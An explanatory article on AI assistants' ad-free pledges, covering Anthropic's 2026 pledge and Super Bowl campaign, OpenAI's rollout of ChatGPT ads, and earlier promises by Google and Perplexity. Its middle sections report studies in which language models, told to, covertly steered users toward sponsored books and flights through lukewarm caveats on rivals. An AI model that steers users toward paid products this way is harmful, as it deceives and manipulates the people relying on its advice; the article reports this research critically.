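# Ad-free pledges and subscription funding as protection for the neutrality of AI assistants

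## What an ad-free pledge is meant to protect

An ad-free pledge is a company's public statement that an AI assistant, or one tier of it, will carry no advertising. AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. People ask them about mortgages, rashes and running shoes, and often act on the answers, so it matters whether anyone has paid to influence those answers. Companies offer the pledge as a reason to believe that nobody has.

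As of early December 2026, ChatGPT shows ads to people on its free and low-cost tiers. OpenAI's finance chief said ad revenue reached an annualized pace of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Claude shows no ads, and the documents Anthropic filed in October to list its shares include no ad tier or sponsored answers, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

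### How assistants earn money

Every reply uses computing power that someone has to pay for. The most familiar source of funding is the subscription, a flat monthly fee. OpenAI priced ChatGPT Go, its low-cost plan, at $8 a month in the United States. Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for the amount of text or computation the model processes. Software developers usually pay this way for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Business contracts cover whole organisations and may combine a fee per employee with a charge for use. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst put business customers at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them spending over $1 million a year as of April 2026.

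The other two sources bring in money from third parties. Advertisers pay for users' attention, and merchants may pay a commission, a cut of the sale when a user buys something through the assistant. OpenAI draws on most of this range. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside consumer subscriptions, business products and usage-based APIs, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* also includes e-commerce in the company's revenue strategy.

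Advertising appeals to OpenAI because most ChatGPT users don't subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. Ads let OpenAI earn money from the other seventeen without charging them. By contrast, Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue came entirely from metered usage and subscriptions, and reached $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier.

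### Neutrality and two kinds of advertising

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the February 2026 post in which the company made its ad-free pledge, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for help with sleeping badly. Anthropic argues that an assistant with no advertising incentive would explore possible causes, such as stress, environment and habits, based on what might help the user most. An assistant funded by ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

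Neutrality here means that the company and its model choose answers for the user's benefit, unaffected by who pays the company or what earns it money. A neutral assistant may still give bad advice about sleep because the model is ignorant. It may also recommend a new mattress to someone whose back hurts every morning, if that is the best suggestion. An answer can also be accurate without being neutral. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of advertisements inside seemingly neutral replies, which carry a hidden commercial purpose while "not being inaccurate." The test of neutrality is whether the user would have received the same answer if nobody had stood to gain from a different one. A reader can't determine this from the answer alone.

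Advertising can touch the sleepless user's conversation in two ways. An adjacent ad is a labelled advertisement next to or below the answer and separate from its text. The user reads about stress and habits, and underneath sits a box, marked as sponsored, with an offer on mattresses. This is the form OpenAI chose. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised ads that are "always separate and clearly labeled" and that have no influence on the answers. (The sleepless user might see no ad at all, since OpenAI's rules for its initial test barred ads near health and mental health topics. Whether the software would class a question about tiredness as health or as bedding is another matter.)

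In-answer influence is a payment or commercial interest that changes the answer itself. In this case, the assistant mentions stress and habits in a sentence, then explains warmly and at length why a particular magnesium supplement suits people in the user's situation, with no box to set the promotion apart. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) calls the fully commercial version, in which the model blends an ad into a reply that otherwise looks organic, "generated native advertising". The name comes from the native ads that publishers design to look like news articles.

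Producing such an answer takes little engineering. The company, or any business that builds a product on its model, can tell the model what to favour. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines a study in which Wu and colleagues nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. A company can also alter the model's output. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a tool built by Zhang and colleagues that rewrites a finished response to include sponsored content. Or the company can train a preference into the model, which leaves no instruction for anyone to find.

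The two forms of advertising affect neutrality differently. An adjacent ad leaves the answer intact, so a company that sells only such ads may still give neutral answers, but it has a motive to interfere. Anthropic argues that separate ads reward engagement, meaning the time people spend with the product and how often they return, whereas the most useful reply to the sleepless user might be a short one that ends the conversation. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic is describing an incentive and OpenAI a policy for resisting it.

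### Why a written answer hides more than a list

Someone who types "can't sleep" into a search engine gets a page of links, some of them labeled as sponsored. The user can skip those, install an ad blocker or compare the results. An AI assistant gives a single written answer. The same model determines which remedies appear, in what order and how enthusiastically they are described, and the user can't scroll down to find the ones it left out.

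*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. It reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a title from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score below is the share of a participant's guesses that were correct, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed nothing scored as zero.

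| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

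Participants were worst at detecting advertising on the search page, so these figures do not show that people spot it more easily in lists than in conversation. The comparison is a little unfair to search, because real search engines generally label their ads and this one did not. The search page also barely changed anyone's choice, so there was little influence to notice. Persuasive wording affected choices more than the chat format itself. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had no significant effect compared with search, but the persuasive model roughly tripled the rate at which participants picked them, and most participants still did not notice the advertising.

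The models' habits most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Personal appeals had a weaker association, and superlatives, which the models used almost every time, had no significant one. Salvi and colleagues caution that these are associations, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, in the sleep example, an assistant could help a supplement maker without lying about its pills, just by remarking that results from a regular bedtime vary, and a reader would have no obvious way to notice that the advice was lukewarm.

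The warning and the "Sponsored" tags roughly doubled detection, but the drop in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people took the tag as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the model's arguments. Disclosure also had limited effect in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a smaller study with 179 participants, where 49% noticed no ads in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot disclosed them. Participants rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but they trusted the chatbot less once it disclosed the ads. This gives a company that cares only about revenue a reason not to disclose them.

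These findings are limited as evidence about real assistants. Salvi and colleagues instructed the models to persuade and did not observe a company doing so, and choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision. Presentation can also work in the user's favour. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a simple remedy, a short request for a table, which makes a conversation look more like a list. The paper's strongest countermeasure cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models, but it only helps users who already suspect something.

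The company also learns more from a conversation than from a search. The user may type only two or three words into a search engine but tell an assistant that the trouble began after a separation, that they drink in the evening and that work is going badly, because these details improve the advice. Anthropic says that people reveal more to an assistant than in a search query, and that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, though it gives no figure. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which has the opposite policy on ads, also describes ChatGPT as something people trust with important and personal tasks.

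The details that help an assistant give better advice can also improve a sales pitch. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, so a mattress company, for example, doesn't see what the user told the assistant. OpenAI can still use that information to decide when a mattress ad would be relevant. This is a separate issue from privacy and closer to the one an ad-free pledge addresses.

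### The reasoning behind a pledge

Stripped down, the case for trusting an ad-free assistant has three steps:

1. The company takes no money from advertisers.
2. So it has no advertiser's interest to serve.
3. So its answers are neutral.

The step from 1 to 2 is the strong part of the argument. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, describes the advertiser as a "second customer", and the one with the real money, so the developer gradually shifts from improving the tool for its users to making its users more useful to advertisers. Without advertisers, the developer doesn't have that incentive. Anthropic adds that developers of language models do not yet understand well how the goals they set in training turn into behaviour, so a revenue goal might affect answers in ways that nobody at the company intended.

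None of this shows that ads make neutral answers impossible. OpenAI says it can sell the space below an answer while keeping the answer independent, and that the income pays for better access for people who cannot or will not subscribe. Anthropic concedes that other companies might reasonably reach a different conclusion, but argues that, in the history of ad-supported products, advertising incentives tend to spread as they become part of revenue targets, and once-clear boundaries blur. Removing advertisers is therefore best understood as removing one motive to bias answers. Neutrality does not require it, and whether it is enough depends on whether the promise lasts, whether other incentives remain, and whether outsiders can check.

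Step 1 describes only the present. Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach, which leaves a change possible. A later change matters more for an assistant than for a search engine, because a user who has spent two years telling an assistant about insomnia, medication and a marriage cannot take that information back if the business model changes.

The step from 2 to 3 assumes that only advertisers' money could influence the answer, which the pledge does not establish. A company that charges by the amount of text processed earns more from a long reply about sleep than from a short one. A company that takes commissions gains if the user books a sleep clinic through the assistant. Investors and business partners have interests too. Rijo notes that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic,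 supply much of its computing power and resell its models. No source here shows that any of these ties has changed an answer from Claude, but a pledge to carry no ads does not rule out other commercial influence.

Users also cannot tell why an assistant recommends a product. If it recommends the magnesium supplement to the sleepless user, the answer could read the same whether somebody paid for the mention, the training text biased the model toward magnesium, or magnesium is good advice for this person. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this objection to ChatGPT's labelled ads, arguing that without access to the training data or to the later adjustments known as fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether the company has tweaked responses to favour a product. The objection applies equally to an assistant with no ads. Users can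 check a pledge not to place ads beside answers, because they would see the ads. But influence within the answers, which is what bears on neutrality, could begin without any change visible to them.

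## Anthropic's 2026 pledge and campaign, clause by clause

Anthropic published its pledge on 4 February 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI confirmed that ads were coming to ChatGPT. Four days later, it advertised a similar message during the Super Bowl, one of the most-watched broadcasts on US television. The post is about a thousand words long and nearly all explanation, with the pledge itself taking up two sentences.

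### The three promises

Anthropic first states that "Claude will remain ad-free" and then makes three specific commitments. Users will not see sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and those responses will not include "third-party product placements our users did not ask for". The wording does not limit the pledge to paying customers, so it also covers free users.

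The promise about sponsored links covers ads placed next to conversations. It is the easiest promise to hold the company to because a breach would be visible. Read literally, it covers only links and not other formats such as video, but the general statement that Claude will remain ad-free covers those too.

The promise about influence is the one that bears on neutrality, and it depends on who counts as an advertiser, a word Anthropic doesn't define. A mattress company that pays for a mention plainly counts. A booking site that pays a commission on each reservation might call itself a partner, and a cloud provider that owns shares in Anthropic is an investor. A commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026), a same-day item on a technology news forum, predicted without offering evidence that ads would arrive as kickbacks for recommending one product over another.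 Whether a company that pays such kickbacks is an advertiser could be disputed.

The promise about product placements has two qualifiers. "Third-party" leaves out Anthropic's own products, so Claude could recommend a more expensive Claude plan without breaking the promise. Another Slashdot commenter, who pays for Claude, complained about constant pop-ups offering an upgrade. "Did not ask for" is harder to interpret. Someone who asks for running shoes has asked to hear about products, though presumably not paid placements. If a shoe company paid to appear in that answer, Anthropic could argue that the user had asked for a recommendation, but it would still have broken the promise about influence.

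Anthropic does not say whether "our users" includes the users of products that operators, meaning other businesses, build on Claude. This matters in practice because Anthropic now offers retailers designs for shopping agents built on its models, according to Digital Commerce 360.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic ties the pledge to Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have and guides Claude's training. Helpfulness is one of the constitution's core principles, and Anthropic argues that ad revenue would create incentives against it. Anthropic also points to early research on how AI models affect users. Some people find support they couldn't get elsewhere, but models may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. Anthropic says that introducing advertising incentives "at this stage" would add another level of complexity. This argument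 supports delaying ads as much as ruling them out, and it would be much weaker if researchers came to understand these effects well.

Anthropic's case against ads depends most on its claim that ad incentives expand, because its other reasons don't rule out every kind of ad. Anthropic concedes that more transparent ads, or ads that users opt in to, might avoid some of its concerns, but it rejects these too, citing the history of ad-supported products.

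Anthropic cites no study and names no product whose limits on ads weakened in this way. The mechanism is plausible, since a team with a revenue target can often meet it by loosening a rule slightly, and next year's target then starts from the looser rule. But the same argument applies to commissions on purchases, which the post leaves room for and which would also enter revenue targets. And if revenue pressure can weaken the limits a company sets on its ads, it can presumably weaken a decision to have none.

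### What the post leaves open

Anthropic's pledge still allows commerce in Claude. The company says it is particularly interested in agentic commerce, in which Claude would handle a purchase or booking from start to finish, and it expects to add more links to outside tools like Figma, Asana and Canva. Its rule is that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate these interactions.

That rule governs who starts a transaction but not who pays Anthropic for it. If a user asks Claude to book a hotel, Claude has followed the rule whether or not the hotel gives Anthropic a share of the bill. The Decoder noted when the pledge came out that Anthropic could earn money from such purchases. In the post, Anthropic neither announces commissions nor rules them out.

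Anthropic commits that users "won't see" sponsored links, but its language again softens on shopping questions. It says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer, and adds, "We'd like to preserve that." Because this is a wish and not a commitment, users have much less to hold the company to.

A paragraph about access and prices ends with a sentence that leaves Anthropic room to change its policy. If the company needs to "revisit this approach", it promises to be open about why. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) quoted the sentence the same day and said the company had given itself "an out". Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026), also published that day, called the pledge "a line in the sand" and did not mention that Anthropic might revisit it.

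The phrase "this approach" is somewhat ambiguous. The preceding sentence is about smaller models, cheaper subscriptions and regional pricing, so on a narrow reading Anthropic reserves only the right to change how it pays for wider access. On a broader reading, it also reserves the right to change the ad-free pledge itself. The broader reading is more natural because the same paragraph begins with the aim of expanding access without selling users' attention or data to advertisers, and it appears under the heading "Our approach", in a passage that sets out the whole business model. The difference may not matter much, since advertising is the obvious other way to pay for free users.

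The sentence commits Anthropic to little. The company decides when it "needs" to revisit the approach. It owes users an explanation but no advance notice, so it could meet the commitment with a post on the morning the first ads appeared. The sentence also doesn't cover whether Anthropic could use conversations from the ad-free years to choose ads later.

Anthropic's public promise to explain a change of course still has some value. If the company quietly began selling influence over answers, it would break that promise as well as the one about advertisers, though users might never find out.

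"Will remain" and "won't see" are promises in ordinary English, but Anthropic sets no term for the pledge, names no penalty for breaking it and provides for no outside check. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that the word "never" doesn't appear either, and concluded that the company doesn't "really make promises", which goes too far.

### The Super Bowl films

The campaign, "A Time and a Place", consists of four short films by the advertising agency Mother. Each opens with one word on screen: "betrayal", "deception", "treachery" or "violation", according to Fortune (2026). An ordinary person then asks for advice from a chatbot, played by an actor with a slightly artificial voice. The chatbot is helpful at first, then breaks off to sell something.

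Anthropic bought airtime on the day of the game for two of the films. The Stable lists a 60-second film scheduled for the half hour before kick-off and a 30-second one for the game itself, with an expected combined audience of 120 million.

In the longer film, a man asks a therapist how to communicate better with his mother. The therapist makes some reasonable suggestions, then plugs a dating site that matches younger men with older women. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* (2026) calls the invented site Golden Encounters. In the shorter film, a man doing pull-ups wants a six-pack quickly. His trainer asks for personal details, as if to write a workout plan, then recommends insoles and offers a discount code. Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* quotes the pitch that the insoles help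 "short kings" stand tall.

Anthropic changed the closing line before the broadcast. The version it released online ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The version that aired said that there is a time and place for ads, and that "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them", according to *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026). The new line dropped both the allusion to OpenAI's plans and the commitment to keep ads out of Claude, leaving only an opinion about AI conversations in general. The change came after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about the films, though the timing alone doesn't show that he caused it.

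Altman had replied on X the day the films appeared online, in a post of about 420 words that Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) printed in full. He said the films were funny and had made him laugh, then asked why Anthropic "would go for something so clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important principle for ads rules out exactly what the films show, and accused Anthropic of using "a deceptive ad to critique theoretical deceptive ads that aren't real".

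Much of Altman's post is about things other than the films' accuracy, such as free access for people who can't pay and the charge that Anthropic is "authoritarian". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, took up the second theme with "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). OpenAI's announced ad format supports Altman on the question of accuracy.

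| | Anthropic's films | OpenAI's announced format |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the ad | In the middle of the advice | At the bottom of the chat, in one planned format |
| Label | None | Clear label |
| Effect on the answer | The advice turns into a pitch | None, by OpenAI's stated principle |
| Sensitive topics | A session with a therapist | No ads in chats about health, mental health or politics |

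The films show ads influencing the assistant's answers, but OpenAI had announced ads placed next to the answers. The films are therefore wrong about ChatGPT on the point that matters most for neutrality. They are fairer about the use of personal details. The trainer collects information about his client and moments later sells him something for short men, and OpenAI says it matches ads to the topic of a conversation and to past chats.

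Anthropic could answer that the films never name ChatGPT, which Tom's Guide confirms for the one about the six-pack. This defence is weak because OpenAI was the rival that had just announced ads, and at least one journalist assumed ChatGPT was the target. Entrepreneur summarised the film about the mother as a man "asking ChatGPT for advice". The better defence is that the films are a comic forecast of where ad incentives lead, though nothing in them indicates this to the viewer. Anthropic is more careful in the written post, where it acknowledges that ads can appear separately from an answer without changing it, and objects to them on other grounds.

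Altman wrote that OpenAI would never run such ads and that "we know our users would reject that", but users can reject only what they notice. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, most participants did not notice when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored titles. A slightly lukewarm description of a competitor's product probably wouldn't cause the outcry that a crude pitch for insoles would.

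The campaign also affects how far to trust the pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, saw the promise of no ads as a "classic brand strategy" that OpenAI could not easily counter because it had already turned towards advertising. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to make the promise when it did, which weakens the promise as evidence of principle. But Anthropic has also paid to become known for having no ads, so introducing them would be more embarrassing.

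### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic does not appear to have edited the post. Copies from June, October and 24 November 2026 have the same wording, and they still contain the lines that MacRumors and Axios quoted on the first day, including the one about revisiting the approach.

Anthropic repeated the pledge in firmer words in April 2026, when it announced connectors for consumer apps such as Booking.com, Instacart and Uber. Connectors let Claude fetch data from outside services or act in them. In the announcement, *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*, the company writes that "Claude is ad-free and will stay that way," and it does not follow this with a sentence allowing for a later change. It adds that conversations with Claude contain no paid placements or sponsored answers.

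Anthropic's help page *How Claude suggests connected apps* is more specific. It says that Claude takes no payment to recommend a connected app, and that the order in which it lists apps reflects what is likely to be useful, "not partnership arrangements". That phrase covers companies that might not call themselves advertisers, which the February post does not clearly do. But the page applies only to connected apps and describes what Claude does now.

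Rijo reported that ads were absent from the October share filing, but this adds little assurance, because describing how a company earns money now doesn't commit it to the same sources later. In November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that Anthropic still ruled out ads in Claude, but said its stock-market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position.

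### How strong a promise it is

AI companies have distanced themselves from advertising in many ways, some of which commit them to far more than others. The table lists these kinds of statement from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of statement | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|
| Personal dislike | Nothing. An executive can dislike ads and sell them anyway |
| "No current plans" | Nothing beyond the day of the statement |
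| Policy | A rule for what the company does now, which it can change without explanation |
| Policy with an exit clause | A rule for the future, and some duty to users if the rule changes |
| Enforceable contract | A duty to particular people, who have a remedy if the company breaks it |

Altman's description of ads as "a last resort for us as a business model", which Prof G Media recalls, expressed personal dislike. It left open the possibility that the company might one day use them. Perplexity, an AI search company that tried ads and then dropped them, is an example of "no current plans". One of its executives said that ads were not a fruitful thing to focus on "right now", and another did not rule out bringing them back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*. Anthropic's help page on connected apps is a policy.

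In its February pledge, Anthropic said that Claude will *remain* ad-free and promised an explanation if that changes. This makes the pledge a policy with an exit clause, which ranks above a plain policy. A plain policy, as the term is used here, describes only the present, so a company can drop it tomorrow without contradicting anything it has said.

The exit clause weakens the February post's promise. If the promise ended at "will remain ad-free", any later ad would break it. With the clause, Anthropic could introduce ads, explain why and claim to have kept its word. The April sentence has no such clause, so its wording is slightly stronger, but if Anthropic changed course, it would presumably cite the February post. Neither text states a remedy for users.

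To bring the pledge close to a contract, Anthropic would have to say how long it lasts, what users can claim if the company breaks it, and who may check compliance. Smaller promises would also help, such as six months' notice of any ads, or a commitment never to select ads using conversations from before the policy changed. That commitment would protect someone who has confided in Claude for years, and it would cost Anthropic nothing as long as Claude stays ad-free.

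## What became of earlier statements against ads

Anthropic's pledge is ten months old, so it doesn't have much of a record yet. Other companies spoke out against advertising earlier, and some have had years to keep or break their word. The closest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive gave much the same reason in 2024 for keeping ads out of an assistant as Anthropic gives now. ChatGPT began showing ads 21 months later.

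### OpenAI, from "last resort" to 100,000 advertisers

Sam Altman made his best-known remarks about ads in a talk at Harvard on 1 May 2024. The date comes from Harvard Magazine, which covered the visit but not those remarks. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) has a fuller quotation but puts the talk in October 2024, which makes the company's change of course seem to have come five months sooner after the talk than it did.

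Altman told the audience that he hated ads, and called this "just a personal bias". He granted that they had given the early internet a business model, but said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and called ads a last resort. He proposed instead that rich people keep paying for OpenAI's products so that people who couldn't pay could use them for free. Elsewhere that year, he said he liked that ChatGPT's users paid and so knew that advertisers had not influenced the answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*. Every ad-free pledge relies on the same inference, that who pays for an assistant determines whose interests shape its answers.

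Altman's tone changed over the following year. In a March 2025 interview, he still didn't like ads much and said he would rather try a fee of about 2% on things people bought after finding them with Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations, with no payments for placement. He also said, "I'm not going to say what we will and will never do." By the middle of the year he was "not totally against" ads. In the autumn he said that Instagram's ads had changed his mind, and that there was probably some ad product that would be a net win for users, though he didn't yet know what it was. But in an internal document, OpenAI's planners were already counting on $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", which Search Engine Land takes to mean ads.

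Altman paused ad development entirely on 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land, when he issued an internal "code red", an order to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that ads were coming, and on 9 February 2026 it began testing them in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Where ads ran | Advertisers | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | Minimum commitment of $200,000 | Not published |
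| 26 March | United States, with three more countries to follow | More than 600 | $100 million |
| 31 August | More than 40 countries | About 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 countries | More than 100,000 since launch | Not published |
| Early December | Not published | Not published | $3 billion |

The March figures come from an OpenAI spokesperson, as reported by Reuters and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. In August, OpenAI opened its ad business in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and added 31 European countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

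OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives an October count of more than 100,000 advertisers that "have run campaigns" since launch, which includes any that tried ads once and left. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* treats this as the number of current advertisers and compares it with 20,000 in late August. It also gives the number of countries as 83, while OpenAI gives 89. OpenAI's number is probably right, because The Information's own figure for September was 63, and adding 26 makes 89.

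OpenAI's revenue figures are annualised, meaning they project its recent pace over twelve months, so a shopping holiday can inflate them. EconoTimes notes that the pace was $2 billion before the holiday period and that nobody yet knows whether the rise to $3 billion will last. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's target for ads was $2.5 billion by year-end. The annualised pace has passed that target, but the money earned during 2026 will not reach it. Ads started in February and took until late August to reach a pace of $1 billion, so on these figures ad revenue for the year can hardly be much more than $1.3 billion.

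The ads themselves also changed. At launch, advertisers paid $60 for every thousand views, and Tubefilter wrote that OpenAI reportedly would not track what users went on to buy. By the end of August, most campaigns paid by the click or bid for outcomes such as sales. OpenAI by then called its Pixel and Conversions API "important foundations" for measurement. Advertisers use these tools to report what people do after seeing or clicking an ad. OpenAI had announced the first test for logged-in adults only. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users.

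OpenAI had presented those early limits as the terms of a test, so it broke no promise by loosening them. The principles it published for ads in January are still in effect. But Anthropic predicted this kind of growth when it made its pledge.

### Whether "last resort" was a promise

At Harvard, Altman said "I hate ads" and called them a "last resort", but he didn't promise to avoid them. The second remark is easier to compare with what OpenAI did, because it implies that the company would try other things first and turn to ads only if those fell short.

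Altman was roughly right about the order of events. OpenAI sold subscriptions, business contracts and developer access before it sold ads. By then it had also introduced its cheaper Go plan in 171 countries and, in September 2025, opened a checkout inside ChatGPT that charged merchants a fee.

It is harder to say whether the other sources had fallen short. On the day it announced ads, OpenAI described its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong". The company took in $20 billion in 2025, and its revenue had roughly tripled every year since 2023, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. But its computing power cost an estimated $9 billion or more that year, and it projected $115 billion in capital spending by 2029. Altman has spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $100 billion from investors at the time of the announcement.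 In *OpenAI Changes Narrative With Ads Push*, Peers thought the ads gave the company something positive to tell them after months of talk that Google was catching up.

So OpenAI had strong sales and a very large need for money at once. In its announcement it did not argue that it had run out of alternatives. It argued that ads would pay for wider access, the same goal that Altman had set out at Harvard with rich subscribers as the means. The sums involved also count against reading the ads as a rescue. In late August they were bringing in money at a pace of $1 billion a year, while SiliconANGLE had the whole company heading for more than $40 billion, which puts ads at about a fortieth of the total. (A company might of course build an ad business for what it will earn in five years' time.)

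OpenAI introduced ads while its other sources of income were growing, so they were not a last resort in the ordinary sense of the words. But it didn't break a promise, and Altman had openly declined to rule ads out eleven months before the first one appeared. Someone who chose ChatGPT in 2024 because its chief executive hated ads had reason to be disappointed but no grounds for a complaint.

### Google and Perplexity

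Google's first statement was more limited. In December 2025, after a report that Google was already talking to advertisers, the executive who runs its advertising worldwide said there were "no current plans" for ads in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Fortune (2026) noted that Google repeated this in January, two days before OpenAI's announcement. In April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said the company was open to ads in Gemini and suggested that ad formats that worked in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, could carry over.

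Around the start of December 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes the job as developing models that combine clues from several messages, identify when a user might be about to buy something, and match that user with advertisers' offers. The listing also includes a requirement that paid content be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but did not change the description. A spokesperson declined to comment and pointed to the remarks from April.

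The headline of Dosi (2026), *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, presents the ads as already on their way. Horne is more careful, since Google has not said when ads might appear, where they would sit or whether paying subscribers would see them. None of this contradicts Google's statement a year earlier that it had "no current plans". Such a statement can go out of date without ever having been false, so it gives users almost nothing to rely on. Google's denial also covered only one app, and its AI answers in Search have carried ads.

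Perplexity had said on its website that search should be free from the influence of advertising-driven models. Adweek pointed this out in April 2024, when the company was preparing to sell ads. That November, Perplexity began showing "sponsored follow-up questions", suggested next questions that brands had paid for. It said that its own technology would write the answers and that the brands could not edit them. It also said that subscriptions alone did not earn enough to fund the revenue sharing it wanted to offer publishers.

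By February 2026 Perplexity had withdrawn its ads. One executive said that ads make users start to doubt everything, which is a commercial argument for an ad-free pledge. The withdrawal suggests that competition for trust can push a company away from ads as well as towards them. The example is small, though, because Perplexity's ads reportedly brought in only about $20,000 in 2024, so dropping them cost it very little. Its executives have not ruled out bringing ads back, so this is more a change of policy than a pledge.

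### Search, messaging and television

The best-known warning about advertising in search came from Google's founders. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, introduced Google in a paper titled *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which included an appendix on advertising. When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have difficulty justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

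Brin and Page worried more about influence on the results than about visible ads. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of their competitors, and they thought this bias would be very hard to detect and that the market would probably tolerate it. They concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine "in the academic realm". Google became a company a few months later and launched AdWords, its self-service system for selling ads next to search results, in October 2000.

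The paper contains an argument and a forecast but no promise to avoid ads, so Google broke no promise by selling them. The case shows that two people can understand the conflict of interest exactly, publish a warning about it, and still build the business they warned about. People still argue about whether Google's results came to favour advertisers, and the history of its statements can't settle that.

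Google later made narrower promises. In their April 2004 letter to prospective shareholders, Brin and Page wrote that Google's results were unbiased and objective, and that the company did not accept payment "for them or for inclusion". In May 2012, Google announced that its US product search would become a paid service in which only merchants who paid could appear. Google labelled the listings as sponsored when it showed them among other search results, so it could say they were ads rather than results. But shoppers who had used product search when listings were free now saw a selection that depended on which merchants had paid. In 2020, Google let merchants list products for free again, alongside the paid listings.

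The other promise was about the format of ads. In December 2005 Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, wrote on the company's blog that there would be no banner ads on its homepage or search results pages, and no "crazy, flashy, graphical doodads" flying around the site. The passage ends with "Ever." In October 2013 Google tested large banner images at the top of results for searches on certain brands, such as Southwest Airlines. A Slashdot commenter had complained that Anthropic's pledge lacks the word "never", but Google's example suggests that the word would not have added much.

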